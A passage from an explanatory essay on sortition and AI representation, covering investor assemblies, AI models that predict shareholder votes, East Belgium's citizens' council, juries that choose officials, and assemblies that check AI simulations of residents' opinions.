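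Investors may also have less to vote on, and no method can represent them on a question that isn't on the ballot. In September, the SEC proposed repealing the rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. In *Lobby Day* (2026), McRitchie calls on Congress to oppose the repeal and says a final vote could come before the 2027 season of shareholder meetings. Average support for these proposals rose to 27.9 percent in 2026, while their number fell, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026).

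### An assembly of investors

Hart and colleagues propose that a large fund draw 150 of its investors by lottery every year. Investors would get lottery tickets in proportion to their savings in the fund, so someone with $200,000 would be about ten times as likely to win a seat as someone with $20,000. Nobody could win more than one seat, and every member would have one vote.

The assembly would meet for two weekends in the fall. On the first weekend, members would choose the topics and a committee of members would pick the experts. The members would spend the next month reading. On the second weekend, they would write voting guidelines, such as supporting cuts in carbon emissions that cost less than $100 a ton. The manager would apply the guidelines. At least at first, the manager could overrule them, but would have to give detailed reasons for doing so.

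This design deals with two weaknesses of political assemblies. Environmentalists can't volunteer in large numbers for an assembly on climate change if nobody knows the topic until after the draw. A fund also has contact details for all its investors, so it could survey them and choose members whose opinions match the whole group's.

Hart and colleagues want to require 60 percent of the vote, or 90 of 150 members, to pass guidelines. A proposal that 49 percent of investors support would pass about 37 percent of the time under a simple majority, but less than 1 percent of the time under the higher threshold. The higher threshold would also block a proposal with 55 percent support in about seven assemblies out of eight, leaving the manager's policy in place. Hart and colleagues accept this because they want early assemblies to be cautious.

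An assembly would cost about $1.1 million, or roughly a dollar for every million dollars in Vanguard's S&P 500 funds. Small assemblies of this kind have already met. In 2024, a Dutch pension fund convened 55 members for three days, and they approved 49 proposals on responsible investment. In 2025, seven Norwegian nonprofits brought together 56 citizens to discuss how Norway should use its oil fund. Both groups only gave advice.

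### Adding up predicted votes

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a third method, in which an AI model predicts each investor's vote. Landemore is a co-author of both this proposal and the one for investor assemblies. The fund would calculate support for a proposal as

support = *v*₁*π*₁ + *v*₂*π*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*π*ₙ

where *v* is an investor's share of the money in the fund and *π* is the predicted probability that this investor supports the proposal. Suppose Rosa, Ines and Walter are the only investors in a fund, and one of its companies faces a proposal to publish what it spends on lobbying.

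| Investor | Invested | Share of the fund | Predicted chance of a yes | Contribution to support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa | $10,000 | 10% | 90% | 9 points |
| Ines | $30,000 | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Walter | $60,000 | 60% | 30% | 18 points |
| Total | $100,000 | 100% | | 51 points |

The proposal has 51 percent support. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each prediction to a yes or a no before adding them up. Rosa and Ines then count as yes and Walter as no, which brings support down to 40 percent.

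The fund must also decide whether to split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority. If it holds 10 percent of the company's shares and splits them 51 to 49, its votes almost cancel out. If it follows the majority, all 10 percent go to yes without rounding and to no with rounding. Whoever decides whether to round and whether to split the votes could therefore decide a close vote without changing any predictions.

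Mistakes about rich investors affect the result more under this formula. If the model put Walter's chance of a yes at 25 percent instead of 30, support would fall to 48 percent. The same mistake about Rosa would change support by half a percentage point.

Fulay and colleagues hope that models will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had studied each proposal. For now, they see AI representatives as "a prelude or a complement" to assemblies, because the models represent separate individuals and nobody has shown that they can reproduce the common position a group reaches by talking. The Shin-Kori simulation supports this caution, since its agents' opinions changed about as much alone as in discussion.

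Share voting is still a good place to test AI representatives. Similar proposals come up every year, so a fund could ask a sample of investors how they would vote and compare their answers with the AI's predictions. Most investors don't vote on these proposals now, so a mediocre model would take little influence away from them. But people who won't choose one policy from a list of five are unlikely to check hundreds of predicted votes, and few users of Habermolt corrected their agents.

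Fund managers have used AI mainly to help with their own decisions. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside voting advisers in the United States and analyze the votes with its own AI tool.

### Using all three in one fund

A fund could combine the three methods. Investors who want a particular policy could choose one, an assembly could write the default for everyone else, and AI models could estimate whether the default suits the people it covers. Hart and colleagues already propose the first two parts, since investors could opt out of the assembly's guidelines and direct their own votes.

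The combination solves the problem of low participation, because investors who do nothing would no longer leave the decision entirely to the manager. However, it gives large investors a new way to exploit the opt-out. Hart and colleagues would let people opt out even after the assembly has decided, so that a devout Catholic, for example, need not support access to abortion. If investors with 30 percent of the money argue against a guideline and lose, they can opt out. The fund then casts 70 percent of its votes one way and 30 percent the other, which cuts its net influence from 100 percent to 40 percent. If those investors win, they can stay in and gain the votes of everyone who wasn't paying attention.

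The combination also makes it harder to know whom to blame. A manager who gets complaints about a vote can point to the assembly, whose members can say they only gave advice. Requiring managers to explain every guideline they overrule helps, but they should also have to explain why they followed the controversial ones.

### An elected chamber beside a random one

The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2021 that Canada should replace its appointed Senate with a randomly selected assembly and keep the elected House of Commons. He thinks each method supplies what the other lacks, because elections provide accountability while lotteries provide equality and some protection against capture by the powerful.

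The random chamber would bring people without political careers into lawmaking, and the elected chamber would preserve parties, opposition and public campaigns. But combining them would also let each chamber blame the other. A party could vote for a popular but reckless tax cut because it expects the random chamber to stop it, then campaign against the people who stopped it. If both chambers passed a bad law, the elected politicians could say that ordinary citizens had approved it.

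The two chambers may also disagree, and each could claim to speak for the public. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a review of research on AI and representation, lists conflicts between deliberative and elected bodies as an unresolved problem.

For ordinary laws, it seems best to give the elected chamber the last word. The random chamber could send a bill back with its reasons, and the elected chamber could then pass it only by a second recorded vote. Voters would know which members had overruled the random chamber. Decisions that are hard to undo could require the agreement of both chambers, because a wrong approval does more lasting harm than a delay. But this requirement also makes existing bad policies harder to change.

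### East Belgium's permanent council

The German-speaking region of Belgium has combined an elected parliament with random selection since 2019. Its parliament created a permanent citizens' council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses topics, calls assemblies of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents to discuss them, and tracks what happens to the recommendations, while parliament keeps the power to make law.

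Unlike in the French climate convention, citizens choose the questions, and the council still exists when politicians would prefer to forget an answer.

The council may have a stronger volunteer bias than the assemblies, because its members come from people who have already served in one. In the earlier example, people who follow politics made up 83 percent of volunteers. If they were also twice as likely to accept a council seat after serving, they would make up about 91 percent of the council. Council members also depend on permanent staff, who know the procedures better than members serving for 18 months.

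Residents are more likely to be selected because the region has fewer than 80,000 people. The council can call up to three assemblies a year, though it has called fewer in practice. If it called three a year with 50 members each, a resident would have about a 12 percent chance of serving in 50 years, assuming 60,000 adults. If France held only three such assemblies a year, almost nobody would serve, so a large country would need many local councils to give people a similar chance.

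### Juries that choose officials

Voters often know very little about candidates for minor offices, such as city auditor or local judge. Simon Threlkeld, a Canadian advocate of sortition, has proposed that randomly selected juries choose such officials. Jurors could spend a week questioning the candidates and reading their records, and a new jury could later decide whether to keep the winner.

From 1268 until 1797, Venice alternated lotteries and elections to choose its head of state, the doge. Members of the ruling council drew lots to form a small group, which elected a larger one. Another lottery then reduced that group, and after several rounds, 41 electors chose the doge. Only nobles could take part, but families found it hard to buy the result because they couldn't predict who the electors would be.

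Juries could make the threat of dismissal more credible, because the people judging an official would have studied the official's work. In the earlier model of elections, replacing voters who are right 60 percent of the time with jurors who are right 80 percent of the time would raise the long-run share of good officeholders from 60 to 80 percent.

But whoever draws up the shortlist would gain much of the power that voters lose, and jurors may be too impressed by candidates who interview well. Nobody could punish the jurors for a bad choice, though a later jury could remove the official.

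Letting juries vote on governments would be riskier than letting them vote on auditors. In a discussion of Equality by Lot's *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), a commenter who is working on his own jury-based design calls government stability an unsolved problem. A government with 55 percent public support would, by chance, lose the vote of a random 101-person jury about 16 percent of the time. If five separate juries judged it during one term, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one rejected it.

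### Models that map arguments for an assembly

AI models can help an assembly without deciding anything. Suppose Rosa's city asks a randomly selected assembly about the $10 charge, and 10,000 residents send in comments, more than the members have time to read. A model could group the comments by argument, show which arguments appear most often, and point out any that are missing from the official briefing. Jang and colleagues mention that officials could also simulate a debate to see which arguments might come up.

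This would weaken the organizers' control over what members hear. It would also give people outside the assembly a way to reach it, which partly answers the complaint that a lottery excludes almost everyone. But whoever designs the map gains influence. Rymon describes how, after the Yellow Vest protests in France, the government and the protesters collected opinions with software from the same company. The government's site limited people to four themes and didn't let them debate. The protesters' site had eight themes, let people argue and vote, and showed which proposals were popular.

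A model might also drop unusual arguments. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comments come from night-shift workers who have no bus home, and the model files them under "public transport". If each of the 150 members also read two comments drawn at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one member saw one of the 100. This would take each member a few minutes.

Claudio Novelli and colleagues have proposed simulating assemblies to find out, for example, how best to select members or run the discussions. Simulations could reveal problems before organizers spend millions on a real assembly, which they can rarely afford to repeat. But simulations would also make it easier to rehearse an assembly in private, so organizers should have to publish every design they try. Models predicted the Shin-Kori result badly, so relying on them to pick the best design would also be unwise.

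### Assemblies that check the models

A city could instead let models predict residents' considered opinions on many minor questions and have assemblies check some of the predictions. Suppose the models answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. If a lottery picks five questions for assemblies to decide, there is about a 42 percent chance that the models got at least one of the five wrong. The city would need to decide in advance what to do if an assembly finds a wrong answer, such as suspending all 100 results. Otherwise, if the assemblies found only one, the city would correct it and keep the other nine.

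This mix allows the models to be checked against a result from real people, which would otherwise not be possible. The check works best for large errors, because an assembly of 150 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after small-group discussions. All six models in the Shin-Kori simulation ended more than 10 points from the real panel, so an assembly would probably have revealed most of these errors. It could easily miss an error of 5 points, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

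The main new weakness is that members may simply approve the prediction. Rymon describes research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems and, over time, lose the skills needed to supervise them. The organizers could keep the prediction sealed until members had voted. They should also stop the models' operator from choosing the questions or the experts, since the operator would want members to approve the predictions.

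*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions that governments should meet before using AI simulations of people.

1. They should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral findings. A prediction of how immigrants would behave may repeat the effects of past discrimination. Once it enters the official record, later models may use it as a baseline.
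2. They should not simulate people without their participation. Asking a community to comment on finished results is not enough. Its members should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and be able to dispute the conclusions.
3. They should not simulate without accountability. Officials should record who made each important choice, let somebody other than the commissioner test the model, and give affected people a way to object.

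Luo and colleagues also warn that an accurate simulation can be dangerous. The same model of immigrants' behavior could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. An assembly can't prevent harmful uses by checking only the model's accuracy, so it should also have to approve what the government uses the model for.

An assembly could help meet the second condition if it included enough of the people concerned. A random 150-person assembly would have only about three members from a group that makes up 2 percent of the public, so the organizers would need to recruit more people from that group for this work.

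The third condition is harder to meet. Luo and colleagues expect the model's developer, the body that commissioned it and the policymaker to blame each other when a simulation does harm. Adding an assembly gives them a fourth group to blame. If Rosa's city introduced the charge after an assembly approved the prediction, the mayor could cite the assembly, its members could say they had checked only the number, and the developer could say the city had asked the wrong question. A law could prevent this by requiring the mayor to sign the decision, publish the prediction beside the assembly's vote, and explain any difference between them. Residents could then hold the mayor responsible at the next election.
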